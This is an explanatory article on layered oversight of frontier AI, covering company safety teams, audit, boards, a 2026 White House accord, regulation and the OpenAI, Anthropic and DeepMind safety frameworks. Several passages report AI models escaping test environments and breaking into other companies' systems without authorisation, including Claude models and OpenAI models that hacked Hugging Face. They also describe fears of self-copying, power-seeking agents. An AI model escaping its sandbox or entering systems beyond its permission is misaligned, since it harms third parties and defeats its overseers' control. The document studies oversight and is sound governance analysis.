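# Layered governance of frontier AI: company safety teams, independent audit, boards, national regulation and international cooperation

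## Frontier AI and the idea of stacked checks

Layered governance of frontier AI means that several separate bodies oversee the most capable AI systems, because any one of them might miss a dangerous fault or have a reason to overlook it. The layers are usually safety teams inside the company that builds the system, outside auditors, the company's board, national regulators and international bodies. Each has its own oversight task and is separate from the others, at least on paper. The idea's most prominent adoption so far came on 29 September 2026, when six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

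A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that a frontier model must be general-purpose, able to do a wide variety of tasks. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop qualifying without changing, as more capable ones appear. This makes the definition hard to use in law, so lawmakers often count the arithmetic operations used in training instead. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and lets the European Commission add models below it that could do large-scale harm, according to *National Governance*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used a threshold ten times higher. The count is a rough measure of capability, but a company can work it out before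 training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

A frontier model could cause severe harm by finding and exploiting software weaknesses for a criminal, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or escaping its developer's control. On loss of control, Schuett cites worries about AI agents that copy themselves, acquire resources and seek power. Smaller failures of control have already happened. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. Some researchers still think talk of catastrophe is overblown.

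### Why one overseer seems too few

The company knows the most about its model because its staff trained it, hold all the test results and can run any experiment they like. But it also earns money from releasing the model and falls behind rivals while it waits. CeSIA acknowledges that voluntary company measures can move faster than government rules, but raises concerns about competitive pressure, weak incentives to account for harm to outsiders, and what entitles a private firm to decide for whole populations. A regulator has less to gain from a release, but it tends to have fewer people who can evaluate an advanced model and depends on the company for much of its information.

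According to CeSIA, good outside scrutiny requires access to the system, a searching attitude, effort in proportion to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. A single regulator that met all these requirements would weaken the case for adding more overseers, but would not remove it. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, so even a competent and disinterested examiner could miss one. A second examiner helps with honest mistakes as well as conflicts of interest, provided that it examines the system in a different way.

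Extra layers slow work down and can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it. The nuclear industry has had longer to consider this problem. In *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), an expert group convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency warns that without leadership from a plant's operator, responsibility spreads so widely that "no single entity feels responsible". The group recommends leaving the prime responsibility with the operator and having everyone else challenge the operator.

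### Running, checking, auditing, deciding

People use "checking" to mean at least four activities, and much confusion about AI oversight comes from treating them as one. A hypothetical example shows how they differ.

A company plans to release a model at the end of the month. Three weeks before the release, its biosecurity testers send the model 200 requests like those a would-be weapon maker might send. The company's rule allows two usable answers, but the model gives nine.

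The testers have run a control. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines a control broadly, as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk. A narrower definition is more useful for frontier AI, where a control is a measure that prevents or detects a dangerous fault. Examples include a capability test, a monitor or a limit on who may use the model. The testers must give the company an honest record of the result, nine against an allowance of two, and their part ends there.

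Engineers now strengthen the filter that should block such requests, and the model passes a second run with one usable answer. The checker then examines whether that run used the model version and filter settings that customers will get, and whether the filter blocks the subject or only the nine wordings that got through before. Four of the checker's 50 new requests draw usable answers, so the fault is still there and the engineers go back to work. The checker keeps the item open until a new batch of 50 produces only one usable answer.

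The auditor comes next, and in this case mainly examines the checking and hardly looks at the model. An audit, in Schuett's account, compares something with criteria fixed in advance, as an accounting firm compares a company's books with an accounting standard. The auditor reads the files on the last six releases and finds that the checker wrote fresh requests for four of them. For the other two, with a launch date close, the checker signed off on a summary supplied by the testers. That finding matters more to the company's future safety than the one stray answer, and nobody could have discovered it by looking only at the current model.

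The auditor gives others assurance. The IIA uses the word for a statement, made against established criteria, that is intended to raise stakeholders' confidence. For safety purposes, it is better to reserve the word for justified confidence, given to someone else, that a claim is true, because an auditor who had seen only summaries could sign the same statement and raise confidence just as much.

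The word "audit" is used in several ways. An external audit is carried out by someone outside the organisation being audited. "Internal audit" can mean any audit a company performs on itself, but in corporate governance it means a specific function, independent of senior management, that reports to the board on whether risk management works. Some audits examine the model directly. Schuett treats METR, which tests what models can do autonomously, as an auditor, although METR regards itself as a research organisation.

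Someone still has to decide what to do with the test result. One usable answer in 50 is a higher rate than the company's rule permits, but in so small a sample it may be due to chance. The company could release the model, postpone release for a larger test, or offer the model only to vetted laboratories. Choosing between these options requires judgement about how much risk is acceptable, as well as stop power, meaning the authority to delay or block a model's training, internal use or release. The tester, the checker and the auditor may all lack that authority, in which case the model can be released however carefully they work.

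Combining the roles also creates conflicts of interest. A manager who is responsible for the launch date and also runs the test might raise the allowance from two to three in the last week before launch. An auditor who designed the checking procedure is assessing their own work. The IIA therefore tells internal auditors not to give assurance on activities they are, or recently were, responsible for.

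### The Three Lines Model

Companies in other industries use the Three Lines Model to keep these roles apart. Its origins are unclear, but it seems to have developed around banking supervision in the late 1990s and early 2000s. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when supervisors began to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) first called its version the "Three Lines of Defense", then renamed and rewrote it in 2020 (IIA, 2020). On 8 July 2026, the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a statement addressed mainly to boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new statement keeps the core structure.

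The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and manage its risks as they work. In an AI company, these are the researchers, the engineers and their managers. The second line provides specialist help with risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit. The board oversees all three, and external auditors and supervisory authorities are outside them. The 2020 paper states that the lines are roles rather than departments, and that they all operate at once, so the numbers do not mark stages. The checker in the invented case therefore does second-line work whatever their job title.

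Second-line staff may report straight to the board, and their leaders may have strong protections, but the IIA says in its 2020 paper that they are "never fully independent from management", because their advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. Independence is a defining feature of only the third line. It rests on accountability to the board, unrestricted access to people and data, and freedom from interference in planning and carrying out audits.

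Beginning in 2022, Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the three lines model to AI companies. He argued that clearly assigning roles could expose risks that no team was covering and give boards a more accurate picture of what management was doing. The case for the model relies on experience outside AI, which is mixed. Most listed companies use it, and Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. As of 2023, however, no good study had shown that the three lines as a whole reduce risk, and banks that had them still got into trouble. Fraud is also a fairly well understood hazard, so evidence about preventing it may not apply to AI models whose abilities surprise their developers.

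The model depends on a board that wants bad news and will act on it, since no line can overrule the board. It also depends on information travelling upwards unfiltered, and on having criteria to audit against, which are far less settled for dangerous capabilities than for company accounts. Its purpose is to help an organisation reach its own objectives. The IIA counts the public among possible stakeholders, but the model leaves the board to decide whether public safety outranks a launch date.

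### Defence in depth

The other source of the layered idea is older and starts from the expectation that protections will fail. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, traces the history of the phrase in the agency's *Defense in Depth*. In the First World War, the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, so that an enemy who broke the front line still faced more defenses behind it. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, had similar "lines of defense", which included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The last was a "last ditch" shutdown device that would have wrecked the reactor to save the people running it.

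A 1957 US government report, quoted by the NRC (2016), argued that the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defense also failed. Wellock dates the first nuclear use of the term "defense in depth" to 1958. Its usage has varied since, as Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*. The glossary entry in the NRC's *Defense-in-depth* describes the core idea as using several independent and redundant layers so that safety never depends on a single layer, however robust.

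The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sorts the protections of a nuclear plant into five levels. Good design and construction prevent abnormal operation. Monitoring and control systems catch it if it occurs, and dedicated safety systems take over if those controls fail. Accident management limits the damage from a severe accident, and emergency services outside the plant deal with any large release of radiation. The levels must be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next, and an operator may not keep running a plant with one element missing just because the others are still in place.

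The Goldsboro accident shows why stacked checks need to be independent of one another. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and the last one held. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the accident to introduce stacked checks to AI developers and warns against relying on one layer or a handful. The number of layers is also a poor measure of safety by itself. A single accident removed three of the four, a near miss from common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several layers at once.

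They recommended defence in depth for frontier AI because the technology resembles others that use it: failure is costly, the systems are complex, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Their layers are mostly safety and security measures. Nuclear safety, which also used defence in depth earlier, had already extended it to institutions. The 2017 IAEA report applies the principle to the bodies around a plant. It calls for a strong industry, a strong regulator and a strong set of outside stakeholders, each independent of the others but open to them, with further layers inside each. For instance, the operator should have an internal safety oversight function outside the line of command that runs the plant, and a board that challenges executives on safety.

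The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi prompted that report. It happened even though Japan had an advanced nuclear industry, an experienced regulator and international peer reviews, including one of its regulatory system in 2007. The IAEA puts much of the blame on a shared assumption that Japanese plants were safe, which discouraged people throughout the system from challenging the level of safety. The accident is the most relevant precedent, and a discouraging one, for anyone who wants to stack institutions around AI.

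Institutions also differ from trenches and reactor walls in a way that the borrowed language hides. A containment building holds back radiation whether or not anyone reads a report, but an auditor's finding has to reach someone with the power to stop the work, who then has to use it. The auditor may also have learned what they know from the team under examination. Layers of oversight can therefore depend on one another for information and action, unlike a series of walls.

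The two parent ideas also conflict over duplication. The Three Lines Model divides labour between the lines. The IIA wants them to coordinate to avoid unnecessary duplication, and Mims describes the 2026 version as encouraging shared planning and shared risk information. Defence in depth relies on redundancy, meaning deliberate duplication, and on layers that do not depend on one another. In the invented case, an auditor who accepts the checker's 50 requests saves the company a week, but one who writes another 50 might find the fault that the first 50 missed.

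## The 2026 White House accord and how the layers divide the work

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was signed less than ten days after the idea came up over dinner. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, it came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before a group of executives had lunch with President Trump on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported the story, citing unnamed sources. Politico confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang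 and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, attributes the pressure for an agreement to many AI security incidents and to calls from developers themselves for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most vocal, arguing for a slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Congress was deadlocked over AI legislation, which Trump opposed anyway, so a pledge was the most likely outcome.

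The accord is about who checks developers, whereas Amodei's essay was about how fast they should go. A company with every layer in place may train its next model as quickly as before, unless its own checks find a fault that it decides to fix first. On the day of the signing, Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", and Huang told them that innovation and safety do not conflict. If Huang is right, few situations will require the power to stop a model. The layers matter most when the two do conflict, such as when a model fails a test a week before its launch.

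Trump signed the accord with Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies develop their own models and rent computing power to other developers, so the accord does not cover even the whole American industry. No Chinese developer signed either.

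The "superintelligence" in the accord's title covers frontier models as they exist now, because Trump ordered federal agencies on the day of the signing to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers generally use the word for AI far more capable than people. Some accounts call the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

### Four layers on one page

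The text fills one page and the signatures a second. Besides describing the four layers, it commits the companies to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. The companies now plan a standards body. The text also raises the possibility of legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

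Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend) during both training and deployment. The risks include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Monitoring during training matters because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as in the Claude incidents.

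The duty to ensure that models do not hack is stronger than the duty to monitor, because it commits a company to a result and not just an effort. A company could fully meet its monitoring duty even as a model grew more dangerous. The company decides what level of capability calls for action, usually in its safety framework, the published policy on what it tests for and how it responds.

The internal checking team makes sure that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes the faults they reveal. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which draws on a White House statement, adds that the team should be "empowered". That could mean the right to see every test record, to insist on a repair, or to hold back a release until the repair works. Only the last of these is stop power, and a company could call its team empowered without granting it.

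An independent "external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls are working. A company can meet this requirement by hiring either one, but the two do different jobs. In the invented biosecurity case, an evaluator who tested only the model could miss the checker's habit of signing off on summaries, and an auditor who read only the files could miss the hole in the filter.

Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the internal and external auditors and the teams running the controls, receives reports from all of them, and ensures that faults get fixed. According to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), Zuckerberg described a narrower role to reporters, saying that boards would independently review auditors' reports. The written version is better because directors who also hear from the testers can notice when an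 auditor's report leaves out something the testers found.

The checking team and the board committee must both make sure that faults get fixed. This overlap helps if each looks for itself, but it could also lead each to assume that the other is handling the problem. The IAEA's experts warned of this danger in nuclear power.

### The dates set in December

For two months the accord had no timetable. Trump had suggested on the day of the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The administration then formed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) writes in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in mid-October. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it also told developers to report rogue behaviour by their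 models.

On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on dates, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists from the White House's statement. Each company commits to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

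Even the commitments carry no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and a company that misses a date will have broken a promise without violating any rule.

The audit has a start date but no end date, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December and wait until 2028 for the first findings without missing a deadline. Of the technical controls, only the minimum standards have a common date. Each company sets its own timeline for the rest.

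The order of the dates is also awkward, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards they need to audit against are due. A company might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would later be judging its own work. If the board committee meets by 31 January, it may have no audit report to read and standards that are only a few days old. Compliance at that point can hardly mean more than having hired the right people on time.

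### Whom does the checking team answer to?

Most of the accord fits the Three Lines Model easily. The teams that run the controls are the first line, though a company might count its specialist testers as second-line staff. The external auditor is outside the lines, and the board committee has the oversight role that the model gives the board. The internal checking team is harder to place. Its job could go to risk specialists who work for management or to internal audit, which answers to the board, and the accord does not settle which.

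The accord's paragraph on the board committee suggests that the checking team is an internal audit function. In Mascellino's summary, the committee is to hear from both internal and external auditors, and the checking team is the only group that could be the internal auditors. If the team is something else, the accord relies on internal auditors but has no provision for companies to appoint them, and it gives the checking team no route to the board.

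Other evidence points towards management. Zuckerberg described the layers of auditing as beginning with "internal risk reviews", which sounds like the work of a risk department. Under the December list, the companies form a team to "monitor model safety", and the headline of Stan's article uses the same phrase for the external auditors. Monitoring a model is a control, and checking whether the monitoring works is a separate job. A company that took the December wording literally could rename its existing safety team, report the task complete by New Year, and have nobody checking its monitoring.

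Who the checker reports to affects what the directors learn. Suppose the checker in the invented company finds, a week before the launch, that four of 50 fresh requests still draw usable answers. If the checker works for the executive in charge of the launch, that executive decides whether to pass the finding on and how to phrase it, and may also set the checker's pay. The directors might eventually read that "some residual issues remain". If the checker reports to the committee, the directors see the figure of four in 50.

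Reporting to the board has drawbacks too. Engineers may talk less freely to someone who answers to the directors, and a committee that meets four times a year cannot settle a question that comes up a week before a launch. In other industries, internal audit often reports to both the chief executive, who handles day-to-day administration, and the board, which approves the audit plan and receives the findings.

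Management can ignore warnings that go no further. Duball recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about model security months before one of the incidents that led to the accord. A separate route to the board would have given those employees someone else to tell, though the directors might not have acted.

Whichever reading a company chooses, the accord requires one role fewer than the Three Lines Model has. If the checking team belongs to management, the external auditor is the first person independent of management to examine the controls. If the team is internal audit, the accord does not require specialists who challenge the engineers day to day. A cautious company would have both kinds of team, which the accord allows.

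### Beyond the company

Under the accord, reports go only as far as the board committee, so regulators and international bodies have to get their information another way. One route is the Super Intelligence Force's request for incident reports. Another is a voluntary 30-day window, created by a US executive order of June 2026, in which developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Some bills in Congress would go further.

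The EU has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. No international body has comparable powers. Existing ones mostly share research and work on common standards and testing methods, using information that governments and companies choose to give them.

The table shows all the governance layers together. Its last column depends heavily on each company's own rules, because none of the accord's four layers includes an explicit power to delay a model.

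| Layer | What it receives | What it decides | To whom it reports | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams running the controls | Test results and monitoring data from training and use | Whether a model stays within the company's limits | Management and the board committee | Single requests or accounts, through filters and access limits; a release only if management allows it |
| Internal checking team | Test records and the list of open faults | Whether the controls work and whether a fault is fixed | Unclear: management, the board committee or both | The closing of a fault; a release only if company rules require the team's approval |
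| External auditor or evaluator | Whatever access the company agrees to give | Whether the controls are working | The board committee | Nothing directly; can refuse to give a favourable opinion |
| Independent board committee | Reports from the control teams and from internal and external auditors | Whether the company has dealt with the faults | The full board | Whatever the full board lets it stop |
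| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Incident reports that it has told developers to send | Deadlines, by agreement with the companies | The White House | Nothing under the accord |
| National regulators and the EU | What the law requires or companies volunteer | Whether a company has followed the law | Governments, legislatures and courts | In the US, no launch under the June 2026 order; in the EU, the sale or use of a model |
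| International bodies | What governments and companies choose to share | Shared standards and scientific findings | Member governments | Nothing inside a company |

The chief executive and senior managers, who normally decide when to release a model, have no row of their own. Under the accord, other people inform, check and oversee them, but they still make the decision. This arrangement is defensible, since somebody has to run the company and the nuclear experts also wanted the operator to keep prime responsibility. But stopping a model against management's wishes requires a board that is willing to overrule its chief executive.

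The external auditor's position is also weak. The auditor may see more than anyone else outside the company but has no power to stop anything. Under the accord, it reports only to the company's directors, so a regulator who could order a halt may never see the report.

### The argument over a voluntary start

Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" and "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and said its purpose was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. Six competitors did agree within days, faster than any legislature could have acted. Speaker Johnson gave a reason to distrust legislation when he said that technical progress had already made the AI principles and laws proposed by an earlier House task force obsolete. A pledge is much easier to update than a statute, but this also means the companies could weaken it at a later meeting.

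Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also welcomes the document as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports, "almost like a constitution". Unlike a constitution, which courts can enforce, the accord has no announced means of enforcement. He also argued that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. That is a fair point about regulators, but it applies equally to the external auditors on whom his own accord depends. External audit, one of the four layers, is largely for show unless some outsiders can understand these models,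 and a government could hire some of those who do.

Trump also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals would make capable inspectors, since they know the technology and benefit from each other's failures. Under the accord, however, each company's reports go to its own board. The companies will meet to discuss standards, but they have no right to see the competitors' test results or audit findings they would need to police each other.

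The central objection to the accord is that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, makes this argument in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution. For example, one company could give its auditor two weeks with a folder of summaries about a single model, while another could give its auditor a year, direct access to every frontier model it trains, and the full incident log. A customer who knew only that both companies had hired an external auditor by 31 December would have no reason to trust the second more than the first.

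The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) accepts that self-regulation could play a part, but only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, goes further. He wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, because he thinks that race drives unsafe decisions. In his view, even well-designed internal checks would work against the company's incentives, which the accord does not change. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly summed up the accord's terms: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

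Wheeler's objection holds for the accord as signed, and the December deadlines resolve only a little of it. They specify when a company must have an auditor but not what the auditor may see. They do make some failures easier to spot. Each company must announce its roadmap, so anyone can check in January whether it has. An auditor's appointment would be almost as easy to confirm if the company named the firm. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the minimum standards are any good, or whether the checking team can report bad news to the board.

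A voluntary promise can also have some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises about their own practices. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. However, Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chair in 2025, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Any such case would need a promise definite enough to break, such as a pledge to hire an auditor by a certain day, rather than one as vague as "robust internal controls".

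The same vagueness would cause trouble if Congress took up the accord's suggestion and turned its steps into law. A statute that copied the accord's text would require every frontier developer to have a checking team, an auditor and a board committee, without specifying what any of them must examine. The best justification for the voluntary period is that it could help lawmakers fill this gap. By February 2027 six companies should have written minimum standards for their controls, and lawmakers could compare them and adopt the strictest workable version. Lawmakers would need to see the standards to do this, but so far the companies have promised only to have them, not to disclose them.

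## Safety teams and internal audit inside the companies

Under the accord, each company decides for itself which capabilities are too dangerous and usually records its decision in its safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks. Their shared features include tests meant to reveal everything a model can do, a timetable for running them, conditions for halting development, and a procedure for changing the policy. OpenAI's process is a good example because the company has published the steps and, in August 2026, had to apply them to a model it thought might be too dangerous to keep training as before.

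### How a model gets approved at OpenAI

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests for three kinds of capability that could lead to "severe harm": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. By severe harm it means that thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

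Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

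The testers start with automated tests. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Before each test, the company chooses a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, slower and more expensive work can follow, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

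The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. It must cover both harm by malicious users and harm the model causes without being directed to. The group can then ask for more evidence, or recommend release, stronger safeguards or a more restricted release.

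OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may reject the group's advice. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without consulting it, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording. A board committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

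The group therefore has expertise but cannot stop a launch. Its work is second-line under the Three Lines Model, but it has little independence even for that role, because a member who keeps recommending against profitable launches needs to be reappointed by the people who wanted them. Documentation offers some protection. OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so an executive who overrides the group should at least leave evidence of it.

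Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, describes a response plan for safety incidents. A warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user or the press. Staff judge how serious the incident is, look for the root cause, fix the fault and work out whether the law requires a report. For each model it releases, the company must also write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement, which gives later reviewers specific claims to test.

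OpenAI (2026) published this second framework in May and said the older one was still the foundation. The newer, legal document defines disaster as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses, while the older framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties. The law could therefore require the company to manage a model's risk even if the potential harm is far smaller than what its main framework is meant to prevent.

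OpenAI's safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" risk, and much depends on how the company interprets that phrase. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, especially on models that misbehave inside the company, but complained that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Those conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

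### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a similar pair of reports, as OpenAI acknowledges. The main difference is that, under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The directors must approve changes to the policy, as Schuett notes, and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of those directors.

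Requiring a second signature is an improvement on OpenAI's arrangement, provided that the officer can refuse to sign without losing the job. But the officer is still a member of management, and the policy does not help if both signatories overlook the same risk.

Google DeepMind spreads the responsibility more widely and describes it less precisely. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. Google has several internal councils that might do this, and outsiders cannot easily tell which would make the final decision or which executive could overrule it.

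| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | The board |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who prepare the capability and safeguards reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board, through its general authority over management |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not specified |

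### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each company on each criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

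Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most frameworks were far below what the industry had already shown to be possible.

The widest gap was in governance, where the combined best practice scored 75% and the median company 20%. This gap is also the hardest to excuse, because appointing a senior risk officer, unlike measuring some of the risks of frontier AI, requires no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

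All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most also avoided firm commitments on major steps, using phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause in development. Stelling and colleagues point out that several companies measure their risk against that of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Vague wording matters more now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

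The low scores do not prove that the companies are careless. The researchers assessed the commitments in the documents, not what staff do, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and some scores depended on judgement. The benchmark also compares a young industry with ones that have decades of accidents behind them. Even so, outsiders have to rely mostly on the frameworks, and these gave them little basis for predicting what a company would do when a test went wrong.

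### Models used only inside the company

A company's staff may use a model long before customers do, though most public attention falls on releases. The model may have access to the company's code and computers before its safeguards are finished. OpenAI's framework covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the state of the art. It also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with High cyber capability before the company uses the model internally at large scale.

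Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The trial revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had learned. Keeping the trial small was a successful control, but the advisory group relies on the same sort of testing that missed these failures when it recommends a release.

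In the other incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then stopped running models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and resumed this work in stages.

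Within weeks, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

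OpenAI confirmed a wider pause on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did some work on Astra in environments that met the strictest requirements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by 1 September the company had concluded from further tests that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

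Whether OpenAI obeyed its own framework is debatable. The 2025 text required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The text did not include that standard, and OpenAI expected to add more before any of its models reached the Critical level. In mid-August it was still promising to revise the framework. OpenAI could reply that Astra was only suspected of being Critical until September and that its new controls amounted to the missing standard, but it would still have been writing the rules for a Critical model after it had probably built one.

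The pause is still good evidence that a safety framework can affect training. A threshold written more than a year earlier gave the company a reason to act within a day, at what it described as great cost and delay to research. But the Hugging Face attack also helped prompt the pause, and executives chose how much to stop and for how long. Nobody could have predicted from the framework in July which runs would continue.

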